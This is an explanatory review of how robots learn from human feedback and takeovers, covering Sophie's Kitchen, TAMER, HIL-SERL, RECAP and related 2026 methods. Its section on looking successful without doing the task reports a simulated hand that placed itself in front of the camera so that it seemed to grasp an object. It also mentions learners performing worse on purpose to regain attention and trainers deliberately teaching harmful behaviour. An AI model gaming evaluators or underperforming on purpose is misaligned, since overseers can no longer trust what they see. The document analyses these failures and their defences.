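5. Test the method in a simulated home.

They report in their conclusion that they had completed the second stage. Storage and rules, which would make the method new, were still to come, as was the simulated home.

The published results are two graphs from pole balancing, each covering 300 attempts. One shows a deep reinforcement learning program learning alone, and the other compares it with a learner advised by a simulated trainer. Soni and colleagues report "noticeable improvements" in learning speed but give no figure. They describe the trainer as 100% accurate and responsive. If that means it advised on every step, as the optimistic trainer did in the earlier study, the advised learner's score mostly measures how well the trainer balances a pole.

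The paper also uses the abbreviation IRL for both interactive reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program works out a reward by watching someone's behaviour. Part of its case for home robots is about the inverse method, which the researchers did not test.

The claim of faster training therefore rests on one comparison in pole balancing, with a trainer that never made a mistake and a learner that did not store the trainer's advice. The paper does not test the claim that trainers would repeat themselves less. The best support for that claim is the work of Bignold and colleagues with two simulated cars, which also used programs as trainers.

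## How people teach robots, and what goes wrong with their feedback

People's mistakes follow patterns, unlike the random mistakes of the simulated trainers in the mountain-car and pole-balancing experiments. A robot can also misread feedback that makes sense to the person giving it. Researchers have studied both problems since the mid-2000s, at first by having people score a robot's actions and more recently by having them take over its controls.

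### Sophie's Kitchen

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a baking tray and put the tray in the oven. The robot could turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. A disaster, such as putting the eggs in the oven, earned a reward of −1 and ended the attempt.

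Sophie learned by Q-learning. At any moment, the trainer could send a reward between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse up or down, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The researchers told people that they could use rewards to give feedback but not to tell Sophie what to do. They recorded the clicks only to find out what people meant. Sophie's program did not use them and treated every reward as a judgement of the whole current situation.

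All but one of the trainers succeeded, but many used rewards not only as feedback but also to suggest what Sophie should do next. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 people gave rewards for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. Sophie had not yet done anything useful with these objects, so the praise could only mean "use this next". Q-learning then credited the praise to whatever Sophie had just done, such as turning towards the shelf.

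People also praised more than they criticised. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Several said in interviews they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people stopped criticising because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to criticism.

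Generous praise can trap Sophie in the same kind of loop as the robot that kept lifting its mug. With Sophie's discount factor of 0.75, earning a reward of 0.5 every other step by picking up the flour is worth 1.14 in total, while a reward of 1 for a cake ten steps away is worth 0.06.

A trainer who notices this can stop the praise, and the people in the study did adjust to what they saw. They gave more feedback over the first three quarters of training because they realised it was working, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to tail off. By the third quarter, many people were giving about one reward per action. People also stopped clicking on objects once they noticed that it made no difference. The same action could therefore earn different rewards early and late in training, whereas Q-learning assumes that the reward follows a fixed rule.

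In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave trainers a way to guide Sophie that was separate from reward. A trainer could point to an object before Sophie acted, and Sophie would then choose among the actions involving it. In a new study with people, the guidance significantly improved learning on several measures. The gain may have come partly from the extra information in the guidance and partly from cleaner rewards, since people no longer had to use praise to guide Sophie.

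The same approach works for encouragement. *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* describes an experiment in which people were less likely to use the scoring button to motivate the learner when they had a separate button for doing so. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) also proposed making the learner's intentions visible. For example, according to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page, a robot could look towards what it is about to act on. A person can then object before the robot acts.

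### Learning the trainer's judgement

In 2009, Knox and Stone proposed a different way to use scores, called TAMER, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The robot does not add a person's scores to its reward. It trains a model, Ĥ(s,a), to predict the score that the person would give to action *a* in state *s*, and then takes the action with the highest prediction:

a = argmax Ĥ(s,a)

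The robot does not add up future scores, because TAMER assumes that the trainer has already considered where an action leads. The robot therefore avoids Sophie's loop. If a trainer gives 0.8 to the action that finishes a task and 0.3 to a useless one, a TAMER robot compares the two scores and finishes the task.

TAMER also allows for people's slow reactions. If a robot acts five times a second and a person takes a second to respond, the robot has taken five more actions by the time the score arrives. TAMER spreads each score over several recent actions, according to how likely the person was to be reacting to each one.

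However, the robot still credits past actions with praise meant for a future one. In the basic method, the trainer's feedback is also the robot's only measure of success, so it cannot detect when the trainer is wrong.

### Scoring an action or recommending one

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bignold and colleagues asked some people to score the learner's last action and others to recommend its next one. The results favoured recommendations and influenced the design of the sorting experiment. The trial also provided the accuracy and frequency figures for the "realistic" simulated trainers.

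The task, mountain car, may partly explain the advantage of recommendations. Someone recommending the next action has to plan for the car to roll backwards first, while someone scoring the last action may mark it down for moving the car away from the goal.

Recommending an action is also easy when there are only three to choose from. But a robot arm moves continuously in several directions at once, and few people could describe the right movement or pick it from a menu. They can steer the arm with a controller instead.

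### When people take over, and how well they do

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people who already knew how to steer a robot remotely. They supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, and the researchers recorded about 2,000 attempts. The researchers also trained a separate program to do each task well and judged the people's corrections against its action values.

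People rarely reacted to a single bad move. By the yardstick, the robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. The difference was that its progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. The researchers expressed this as a rule, where V is the yardstick's estimate of how promising a state is:

V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ

The best fit used a window of *k* = 9 steps and a threshold of δ = −0.158. Because the threshold is negative, the rule applies only when V falls, so it describes a setback more than a pause. The rule predicted 61% of takeovers, but only 17.5% of its predictions were right, compared with 8.4% for random guesses. The participants had learned an intervention protocol beforehand, which may have encouraged them to watch for slow progress.

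The person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. In the rest, the robot's choice was at least as good. Of whole takeovers, 30.1% left the robot further from its goal than it was when the person stepped in.

Some of these corrections may be better than their scores suggest. Teegavarapu and colleagues point out that a person might grasp an object from the left when the finished policy would grasp it from the right. A measure based on one approach can undervalue the first moves of the other. But the corrections also scored worse than ordinary human demonstrations. After a typical correction, the robot needed about 3.2 times as many steps to finish as it would have after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations.

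These findings affect how much anyone can conclude from simulated trainers. When Teegavarapu and colleagues changed the rule for when a simulated trainer stepped in, the ranking of learning methods changed. Under their progress rule, six methods ranked in the same order as in a test with four people, although that test covered only two tasks. The simulated trainers in the persistent-advice experiments gave advice on a fixed share of steps regardless of how the learner was doing, so people might produce different rankings there.

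### Learning from imperfect corrections

A robot that copies a person's bad correction learns a bad habit. Four methods from 2026 are designed to let robots learn from human takeovers without simply copying them, and they differ in how far they assume the person's actions are correct.

Q-OIL treats a correction as a hint about what to explore. It adds a small bonus, *b*, to every step that a person controls, and it trains two critics on these steps:

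Task critic: r + γ·Q_task(s′,a′)

Optimistic critic: r + b + γ·Q_task(s′,a′)

The robot improves its policy using the optimistic critic. But the value of the next state always comes from the task critic, so the bonus cannot spread back to the mistakes that led to the takeover. With a single critic and the researchers' settings (*b* = 0.025 and γ = 0.99), a 20-step takeover would add about 0.46 to the value of the state just before it, nearly half the reward for finishing the task. The robot could then learn to get stuck in order to receive the bonus.

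Teegavarapu and colleagues tested Q-OIL on a two-armed robot that started with a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 trials, but never succeeded when the method was used without the bonus. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of ten trials, compared with 30% without the bonus. In simulation, copying the corrections worked about as well as Q-OIL when the corrections were perfect, and Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest trainers.

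The humanoid robot in *ROVE* is harder to steer than an arm. Even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the robot's hands back as they adjusted to its position. *ROVE* therefore divides each rescued attempt into the robot's own actions, the operator's adjustment and the recovery. The robot loses 1 point per step, plus 500 at the end of the adjustment. If the recovery takes 100 steps, its first state has a value of about −100, while every earlier state has a value below −600. The critic, which learns these values, comes to treat both the robot's mistake and the operator's adjustment as failure.

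The critic in *ROVE* also gives more weight to better outcomes. If one state leads equally often to totals of −100 and −500, an ordinary critic learns the average, −300. The *ROVE* critic weights errors so that it would settle on −220, so a clumsy recovery counts less against a state that also led to a good one. The robot then learns which actions the critic rates highly.

Over three rounds of practice and correction, success at erasing a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80%, and at putting bread in a toaster from 57% to 87%. A policy trained to copy all the corrections did worse than the one the robot started with, and it often hesitated as the operators had. It is less certain how much the boundary helps. When the researchers moved the penalty to the start of the takeover and kept the other settings the same, whiteboard success fell from 65% to 50%, a difference of three trials out of 20.

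In *OHP-RL*, the robot compares the person's action with the one it would now choose itself. The result sets a weight, β, for how strongly the correction should pull on the policy:

β = σ(Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, robot's action))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When the two actions have equal value, the weight β is 0.5, and it rises as the person's action looks better. But it does not drop to zero for bad corrections. The task reward is at most 1, so if the action values stay between 0 and 1, β can only range from about 0.27 to 0.73, and the worst correction would keep more than a third of the influence of the best.

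OHP-RL succeeded in 70% of attempts to push a ball, compared with 46% for the best rival. It moved a sandbag successfully in 68% of attempts, compared with 66% for a rival that imitates people's corrections. When people corrected the robot only by moving it to a safe area, without helping it move the sandbag, success fell to 52% with OHP-RL and 30% with the rival.

These gains may not come mainly from judging the quality of each correction. In a simpler bell-pressing task, the robot succeeded in 76% of attempts when β was 0.5 everywhere, and in 100% when β was trained towards 0.5 where people had intervened and towards 0 elsewhere. The full method also reached 100%, though its robot pressed the bell faster.

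*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* assumes that a person's correction is always better than the robot's action, and reduces the credit for what the robot did before the correction. A separate network, trained on 20 demonstrations, estimates how much of the task is complete, and the method flags steps by looking for a drop in that estimate before the person takes over. If the critic, the network that scores actions, rates the robot's action at 0.7 and the person's at 0.5, the method treats the difference of 0.2 as the critic's error and subtracts up to that amount from the training targets for the flagged steps.

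The method averaged 82.5% success over five tasks, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, which stores corrections without adjusting credit in this way. Much of the gain came from one assembly task, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%. The method's assumption is hard to reconcile with the *Q-OIL* data, in which the robot's action was often as good as the correction. The method probably worked here because the operators were competent and because it penalises only steps where progress seems to have dropped.

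### Looking successful without doing the task

A person can only judge what they can see. Christiano and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. A reward model learned to predict their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r̂(A) / (e^r̂(A) + e^r̂(B))

Here r̂(A) is the total learned reward for clip A. If people choose A over B nine times out of ten, the model learns to give A about 2.2 more reward than B.

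In one task, a simulated hand had to grasp an object. OpenAI reported that the hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The trainers couldn't judge depth from the flat image. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene to make depth easier to see.

The robot did not need any intention to deceive. If a real grasp and a false one look the same, people will choose each about half the time, so the formula gives both the same reward. Hovering in front of an object is easier than grasping it, so trial and error finds it sooner. More feedback on clips from the same camera would not help, because the real and false grasps would still look the same.

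Recent work with physical robots describes milder problems of this kind. In the bell task, an image classifier decided whether the robot had succeeded. Without the preference term, the robot learned to reach the bell quickly but often moved sideways near it, which risked tipping it over. *ROVE* found that a critic trained only on robot data gave too much credit to a half-erased whiteboard. Adding videos of people erasing the board, half of them showing failures, brought its estimates closer to actual progress. This was an error in the critic's estimates, and *ROVE* does not report that a robot learned to leave boards half-erased.

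A robot that learns from approval could push clutter behind the sofa and get the same praise as one that puts it away. More cameras would help in some cases, but it is often better to test the result, for example by lifting an object to see whether the gripper is holding it.

### Trainers in a household

The people in these experiments were mostly better prepared than a typical household. Sophie's trainers rated their machine learning experience at an average of 3.7 out of 7, which Thomaz and colleagues considered above average. The *ROVE* system needed a supervisor as well as an operator wearing motion-capture equipment. In simulation, *Q-OIL* handled poor corrections best, but even its weakest trainers could complete 42% to 58% of the tasks themselves. The sandbag test in *OHP-RL* may better reflect home use, since a worried person is likely to pull a robot away from danger without showing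 it what to do next. People need the least training to use a separate guidance channel because it fits what they already try to do.

Tired trainers cause a different problem when they stop responding. A TAMER robot can keep using its model of their judgement, but it won't learn about new situations. Methods based on takeovers may treat silence as approval. *OHP-RL*, for example, trains β towards zero wherever nobody intervened, whether the robot was doing well or its supervisor had left the room. The published results also count fewer takeovers as a success, although takeovers can fall because the supervisor is bored. Researchers have found that a learner can regain people's attention by performing worse on purpose, but a robot carrying a hot pan shouldn't do this.

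People who live together may also want different things. Suppose one person scores putting mugs on the open shelf at 1 and another scores it at −1. If they give equal amounts of feedback, a TAMER model will predict 0. If the first person gives three times as much, it will predict 0.5, which favours the person who gives more feedback. The preference formula has the same weakness because it treats disagreement as noise around a single shared opinion. A robot that recognised each person could learn a separate model for each, but somebody would still have to decide whose wishes apply in a shared kitchen. The four methods for learning from takeovers don't address this either, because they treat all corrections as if they came from one person.

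Children might praise a robot for dropping things because it is funny, or take over the controls as a game. *Q-OIL* gives its bonus to any takeover, and the bonus fades only if takeovers become rare, so a child who kept playing would stop it from fading. The preference-calibrated method would treat the child's action as the better one by definition. *ROVE* assumes the operator finishes the task, and its reward rules do not cover a takeover that someone abandons halfway.

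Someone could also deliberately teach a robot harmful behaviour. Task reward gives some protection, since *OHP-RL* and *Q-OIL* let the robot move away from corrections that lead to failure. But it only protects against harmful behaviour that makes the task fail. A robot that carries a hot drink too fast past a child still delivers the drink and earns its reward. TAMER offers even less protection, because the attacker's scores would be the robot's only measure of success.

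Part of the defence against this therefore has to be outside the learning process. A manufacturer could restrict who may teach the robot and record who gave each piece of feedback, so that engineers can remove bad feedback and retrain the policy. It could also set limits on speed and force that no feedback can change, much as the fixed filter on the simulated table-cleaning robot kept bad advice from ruining the task.

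## Physical robot arms trained in hours with human takeovers

Several newer methods for learning from takeovers build on HIL-SERL, a system that trains a physical robot arm while an operator stands by to correct it. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it to train 12 skills, such as pushing a memory module into a computer and fitting the panels of an IKEA shelf. Most skills took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, and each finished policy succeeded in all 100 of its test attempts. Other laboratories have since run HIL-SERL on their own tasks, with success rates from 0% to 90%.

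### Preparing a task

HIL-SERL extends SERL, an earlier system that combined trial and error with recorded demonstrations. Its main addition is letting a person take over during training. The person steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller with a cap that slides and twists in every direction.

To set up the reward, the operator first steers the arm through the task about ten times, pressing a button whenever the task is complete. This takes around five minutes and yields roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of anything else. A small neural network, called a classifier, learns to sort images into these two groups. During the robot's training, it gives a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise.

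The classifiers were right on 95% to 99% of test images, but even a small error rate matters because the arm acts ten times a second and the classifier checks the result each time. If it wrongly reported success in 3% of unfinished images, and these errors were independent, 95% of attempts lasting 100 steps would include a false success. Real errors probably cluster in near misses, and Luo and colleagues collected extra images of cases that a classifier might misjudge.

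The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the whole task. To save time, the robot uses a vision network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This network turns each camera image into a short list of numbers. A smaller network combines these numbers with the arm's position, speed and contact forces and outputs the next movement. Separate software converts the movement into motor commands and limits the force in tasks that involve contact.

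### From a takeover to an updated policy

Suppose the robot is inserting a memory module and lowers it slightly off-centre, so that it catches on the edge of the slot. The operator moves the SpaceMouse, and their movements immediately replace the policy's. The operator then lifts the module, shifts it two millimetres and presses it into the slot, which takes 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds.

The computer keeps two replay buffers. One starts with the recorded demonstrations, and the other collects everything that happens in training. The 15 corrected steps go into both buffers, while the robot's own steps go only into the second.

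HIL-SERL learns with an algorithm called RLPD, which draws half of each training batch from each of the two buffers, so the robot's growing experience doesn't crowd out the human examples. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps and the other holds 20,000, the program draws each corrected step 11 times as often as one of the robot's own.

Each batch updates both the critic and the actor. Training adjusts the critic to reduce this loss, where E means the average over the batch:

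L_Q = E[(Q(s,a) − (r + γ·Q̄(s′,a′)))²]

Q̄ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, which keeps the targets steady. The action a′ is the one the current policy would take in the next state, even if a person was steering at the time.

On the last corrected step, the module slides into place, the reward is 1 and the attempt ends, so the target is 1. If the critic's estimate was 0.3, the squared error is 0.49 and training raises the estimate. One step earlier there is no reward, so the target is the value of the action the policy would choose next, multiplied by this task's discount factor of 0.97. If that action is worth 0.8, the target is 0.78. If the policy would still jam the module, with an action worth 0.1, the target is only 0.10. The rescue therefore raises the estimates for earlier steps only as the robot becomes able to finish the job itself.

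The actor has its own loss, in which the action *a* comes from the policy:

L_π = −E[Q(s,a) + α·H(π(·|s))]

H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely its actions vary, and the program adjusts the weight α automatically. Reducing this loss makes the robot favour actions with high values while keeping enough variety to explore. The formula does not reward the robot for copying the operator. A correction influences the policy only by changing the critic's estimates, so the robot can adopt a better movement than the operator's if it finds one. The program periodically sends the updated policy to the arm, which keeps practising in the meantime.

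Luo and colleagues found that policies improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because this makes the critic overestimate values and can make training unstable.

### Results on 12 tasks

For comparison, Luo and colleagues also trained policies for most tasks with HG-DAgger, an imitation method in which a person also takes over but the network only learns to copy them. They matched the number of attempts and aimed for a similar number of interventions. Taking over mid-movement is impractical when whipping a block out of a Jenga tower or flipping an object in a pan, so the imitation policies for those tasks learned instead from 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively.

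| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Resets | Success with imitation | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory module | 1.5 h | Scripted | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Install solid-state drive | 1 h | Scripted | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Pick up and insert USB plug | 2.5 h | Scripted | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Press cable into clip | 1.25 h | By hand | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
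| Fit first shelf side panel | 2 h | Scripted | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Fit second shelf side panel | 1.75 h | Scripted | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Fit shelf top panel | 1 h | Scripted | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fit car dashboard part | 2 h | By hand | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Hand object from arm to arm | 2.5 h | By hand | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit timing belt | 6 h | By hand | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip out Jenga block | 1.25 h | By hand | 8% | – | – |
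| Flip object in pan | 1 h | Scripted | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

HIL-SERL scored 100% on every task in the table, compared with an average of 49.7% for imitation. The reported 101% improvement is relative: the success rate roughly doubled. Succeeding in all 100 attempts is strong evidence of reliability under the test conditions, although a policy that fails 3% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one in 20 tests of that length.

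The researchers also chained the three shelf policies, with scripted movements between them and up to two tries at each stage. The robot assembled the whole shelf in all ten trials, while the imitation policies succeeded once.

HIL-SERL finished in 5.4 seconds on average, 1.8 times faster than imitation, which took 9.6 seconds. It was faster because its discount factor makes earlier rewards worth more, whereas imitation trains the robot to copy people and doesn't reward speed. On the memory task, a reward that arrives after 4.8 seconds (48 steps) is worth 0.97⁴⁸ = 0.23 at the start of the attempt, while one that arrives after 8.3 seconds is worth 0.08.

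The share of steps under human control fell during training and eventually reached zero. Early takeovers were long, and later ones only fixed small mistakes. With HG-DAgger, the share did not fall consistently, so the operator had to keep helping.

To test whether the takeovers were necessary, Luo and colleagues trained the robot on three of the tasks without them and increased the number of demonstrations to 200 to compensate. Success fell to 48% on the memory module and to 0% on the dashboard part. It stayed at 100% for flipping an object, a quick movement that the robot mostly plans in advance. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks. Takeovers therefore seem to matter most when the robot has to react to contact, because the operator can show it how to escape the positions where it gets stuck.

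### HIL-SERL in other laboratories

Later papers compare their methods against HIL-SERL. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it at Tsinghua University in *ReF-HIL*, and a group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore tested it in *UniIntervene* and again in *UniIntervene++*. The table shows each paper's averages over five tasks, including the operator's share of training steps where the paper reports an average for it.

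| Paper | HIL-SERL: success | HIL-SERL: operator's share | New method: success | New method: operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReF-HIL* | 5% | – | 96% | – |
| *UniIntervene* | 81% | 34.3% | 88% | 14.6% |
| *UniIntervene++* | 84% | 54.0% | 90% | 0.8% |

*ReF-HIL* presents a new method that succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of attempts at each of five tasks where HIL-SERL usually failed. HIL-SERL succeeded in 16.7% of attempts to push a T-shaped block into place, 6.7% of attempts to fit a gear and 1.7% of attempts to unscrew a bottle cap. It never inserted a plug or routed a cable with two branches.

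The comparison was fair in several respects. Every method had the same 20 demonstrations, starting positions, inputs and update schedule, and the researchers used the public HIL-SERL code. But the paper's text gives training times only for its own method, which took 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90% success. If HIL-SERL was trained for about as long, it had less time than the one to two and a half hours its developers usually gave it.

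Shorter training time may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups measure time differently. Luo, Xu and colleagues include pauses and scripted movements. Their memory-module policy took 90 minutes to train, but its 32,000 steps amount to 53 minutes of control at ten steps a second. Counting only control time, ten of their 12 tasks took between 30 and 83 minutes. The Tsinghua group reports "active" training time. If that excludes pauses, as the step count does, its robots may have had nearly as much practice as those of Luo, Xu and colleagues.

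HG-DAgger, an imitation method, reached 86.7% on the block and 76.7% on the bottle cap, far above HIL-SERL, whereas HIL-SERL did better in the original experiments. The reversal may have occurred because the methods were compared early in training, when a network that copies people is already useful but a critic is still learning what leads to success. HIL-SERL's settings may also not have suited the new robot. The published error margins can't show which explanation is right, because they come from repeated tests of finished policies, not from repeated training.

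The comparison supports the claim that the new method learns faster, but it doesn't show that HIL-SERL would have failed with more time. It also suggests that other groups can't rely on getting near-perfect results from the published code.

### Making more use of human examples

*ReF-HIL* adds two things to this kind of training. The first is a lower limit on the critic's estimates. A separate network learns from successful human experience how much a sensible action is worth, and training penalises the main critic only when its estimate for that action is lower. If the separate network's estimate is 0.6, training pushes a critic estimate of 0.4 up but does not penalise one of 0.7, since the robot may have found something better.

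The second addition is a "fence" around the movements that people have made in similar situations. Inside it, the robot is free to choose whatever the critic rates most highly. Outside it, the method replaces the critic's estimate with

Q(s,a) = B(s) − (c + d²)

where B is the value of the sensible action, *c* is a small cost per step and *d* is the distance between the two movements. With B = 0.6, *c* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.5, the movement is worth 0.34. An unfamiliar movement can therefore never look better than a familiar one just because the critic has guessed too high.

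On the cable task, the robot succeeded 95% of the time with both additions, about 77% without the fence and 46.7% without the guidance on values. But the fence can also hurt performance. Without it, the robot succeeded at the gear task 100% of the time instead of 95%, and finished sooner.

*Res-HIL*, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, starts from a policy that already imitates people. The researchers freeze this policy and train a second network to add a correction to each of its movements:

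a = a_base + a_residual

The second network initially adds nothing to the imitation policy's movements, so the robot starts out as skilled as that policy. If the policy would move the gripper 4 millimetres to the left and the operator steers it 1 millimetre to the right, the network learns to add 5 millimetres to the right. The robot also loses some reward for the steps just before a takeover, with the largest penalty on the last step.

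The researchers tested five tasks, including pushing a peg into a hole and routing a cable. They trained each method three times and tested it from 50 starting positions. Starting from 20 demonstrations, *Res-HIL* beat HIL-SERL on every task after ten minutes of online training. This is good evidence that Res-HIL learns faster at first, but HIL-SERL normally trains for much longer, so it is weak evidence about which method is better in the end.

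The method also beat imitation policies trained on 100 demonstrations. Recording the demonstrations took from 30 minutes for the peg to an hour for the cable, so a person may make better use of their time by briefly correcting the robot than by recording more demonstrations.

### Letting a program take over

The Singapore group tried to save the operator's time by having a program handle most of the takeovers. *UniIntervene* reports a 57% relative reduction in the operator's share of steps, from 34.3% to 14.6%. The 8.6% gain in success is also relative and amounts to seven more successes in 100 test attempts, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

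The program estimates the robot's progress, V, on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step it looks at the last eight changes in V and calculates a risk score:

R = (1 − V) · Σ 0.9ⁱ · (0.005 − ΔV)

Here ΔV is the change in V from one step to the next, *i* counts back from the present, and 0.005 is the progress expected per step. The program takes over when the score R reaches zero. If V has stayed at 0.2 for eight steps, R is about 0.02 and the program takes over. If V has been rising by 0.01 per step and has just reached 0.2, R is about −0.02 and the robot continues.

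The program then searches a memory of earlier attempts for a similar situation in which the robot went on to make progress, and steers towards the state that followed. The memory holds 120 to 240 such examples for each task, selected from thousands of recorded segments. The 57% saving does not include the work of producing those recordings.

*UniIntervene++*, from October 2026, doesn't need this separate stage. Its scheduler learns by trial and error which of three controllers to use. The first is the policy being trained, and the second steers the arm back to a demonstrated path. The third, CodePolicy, combines ready-made movements into a plan based on estimated object positions. At intervals, the system runs the policy alone for a while to check whether it still needs help.

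With this system, people controlled only 0.77% of training steps. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%. Training took 29 to 131 minutes per task.

The assisting programs and the operator together still controlled 56% of training steps across the five tasks. The researchers tried training without CodePolicy or a human operator on two tasks, and the robot learned neither. CodePolicy is specific to each task, so an engineer's preparation probably offsets some of the work saved for the operator.

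The operator's share is also an unreliable measure, even within one laboratory. For HIL-SERL on the whiteboard task, it was 30.5% in the first paper and 63.1% in the second. For the earlier UniIntervene system, it was 10.9% on that task in both papers, and the share for inserting a tube was also unchanged. The second paper may have reused these older measurements but measured HIL-SERL again, perhaps with a more cautious operator. If so, part of the reported saving comes from a change in the operator, not the method.

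### What training costs in human attention

Training in these papers takes a person's time as well as the robot's. The 12 HIL-SERL policies took 23.75 hours to train, or about two hours each, and an operator had to be ready to intervene throughout. Collecting the demonstrations and classifier images took additional time.

The operator steers for only part of this time. In the Singapore tests of HIL-SERL, people controlled 34% to 54% of steps on average. At those rates, an operator on the memory-module task would steer for 18 to 29 of the 53 minutes of control. The operator can't leave during the rest, because they don't know when the robot will next need help.

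Reducing takeovers therefore saves less attention than it seems to. In the ring task, people controlled 0.3% of 82,000 steps, or about 25 seconds out of 131 minutes. But *UniIntervene++* still needs a person as a safety override, so someone has to watch the whole time, and people are bad at staying alert for rare events.

Resetting the task can be harder work than correcting the robot. A person had to reset five of the 12 HIL-SERL tasks by hand. The timing-belt policy trained for 108,000 steps, and each attempt could last at most 200 steps, so it made at least 540 attempts. The Jenga policy needed about 500 attempts, and after each one a person also recorded whether it had succeeded.

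### From the workbench to a home

HIL-SERL trains a separate policy from scratch for each task. Assembling a single IKEA shelf took three policies and almost five hours of training. At two hours per skill, a household would have to supervise its robot for 60 hours to teach it 30 skills, and many chores would need more than one skill.

The workbenches also lacked much of the variety of a home. In most tasks the starting position varied by between 2 and 8 centimetres, and in three tasks it did not vary at all. In the tasks with the memory module, the drive and the shelf panels, the arm was already holding the part when each attempt began. A mug in a kitchen, by contrast, could be anywhere on the table, behind a cereal box or in someone's hand. Luo and colleagues say they did not test their policies in unstructured environments. They suggest longer training with more variation would help, though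 this would also require more supervision.

A household would also lack a practised operator. *UniIntervene++* describes the need for a skilled person to monitor training constantly as one of the main limits of current systems. Most people could learn to use a SpaceMouse, but they would also have to judge whether a struggling robot is about to learn something or is only stuck. The earlier finding that many corrections by trained operators are no better than the robot's own actions suggests that this judgement is hard even with practice.

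The published results for HIL-SERL cover success, speed and takeovers but not the number of collisions or hard contacts, so they give little evidence about safety near people. Luo and colleagues note that the computer started normally after the robot assembled it, which suggests that training had not damaged its delicate parts. This is useful evidence of gentle handling, but the parts were in known places and nobody was reaching across the bench.

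Some features that helped on the bench could cause problems in a kitchen. The researchers cropped the camera images to the area that mattered for the task, so a child's hand might not appear in the policy's input until it was next to the gripper. The discount factor also favors fast movement whether or not anyone is nearby.

In one demonstration, a person forced the gripper open during a task, and the robot grasped the object again and continued. This persistence is useful on an assembly line, but someone at home who pulls a knife or a hot pan out of the gripper probably wants the robot to stop.

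## Folding laundry in real homes after practice and correction

HIL-SERL trains each policy from scratch. The robotics company Physical Intelligence instead started with a vision-language-action model that had already learned many tasks, then improved it on a few of them through practice and correction. It announced the resulting model, π*0.6, in November 2025. With this model, a pair of robot arms folded laundry for more than two hours in a home that was new to them.

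Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, call the training method RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". It works in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts so far to predict how many steps remain.
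3. A program uses these predictions to mark each of the robot's actions as good or bad.
4. The researchers retrain the robot's model on all the data, with the marks as an extra input.

Practice matters because errors build up in a robot that only copies people. If it puts its gripper slightly in the wrong place, it ends up in a situation that the demonstrations didn't cover, where it is likely to make a bigger mistake. According to Physical Intelligence's own account, *π*0.6* (2025), demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but rarely every time.

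### Predicting how many steps remain

RECAP uses the same reward for every task. The robot loses 1 point per step, receives 0 on the last step of a successful attempt, and loses a large fixed amount if it fails, so the total from any point in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The value function, V, predicts this total from the camera images and the instruction. The researchers divide the total by the longest time the task can take, so V lies between −1 and 0.

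The advantage, A, measures whether a stretch of movement went better than V predicted:

A = rewards collected on the way + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Suppose a folding task lasts at most 200 steps, and V predicts that 100 steps remain, so V = −100/200 = −0.5. Ten steps later the robot has flattened a sleeve, and V predicts that 60 steps remain, so V = −60/200 = −0.3. The reward for the ten steps is −10/200 = −0.05. The advantage is −0.05 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.15.

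If everything had gone as predicted, 90 steps would remain and the advantage would be 0. The robot is 30 steps ahead of that, so its advantage is 30/200, or 0.15. If it had crumpled the shirt and 120 steps remained, the advantage would be −0.15. In the practice rounds, the program looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second if each step is one of the 50 commands the arms receive per second.

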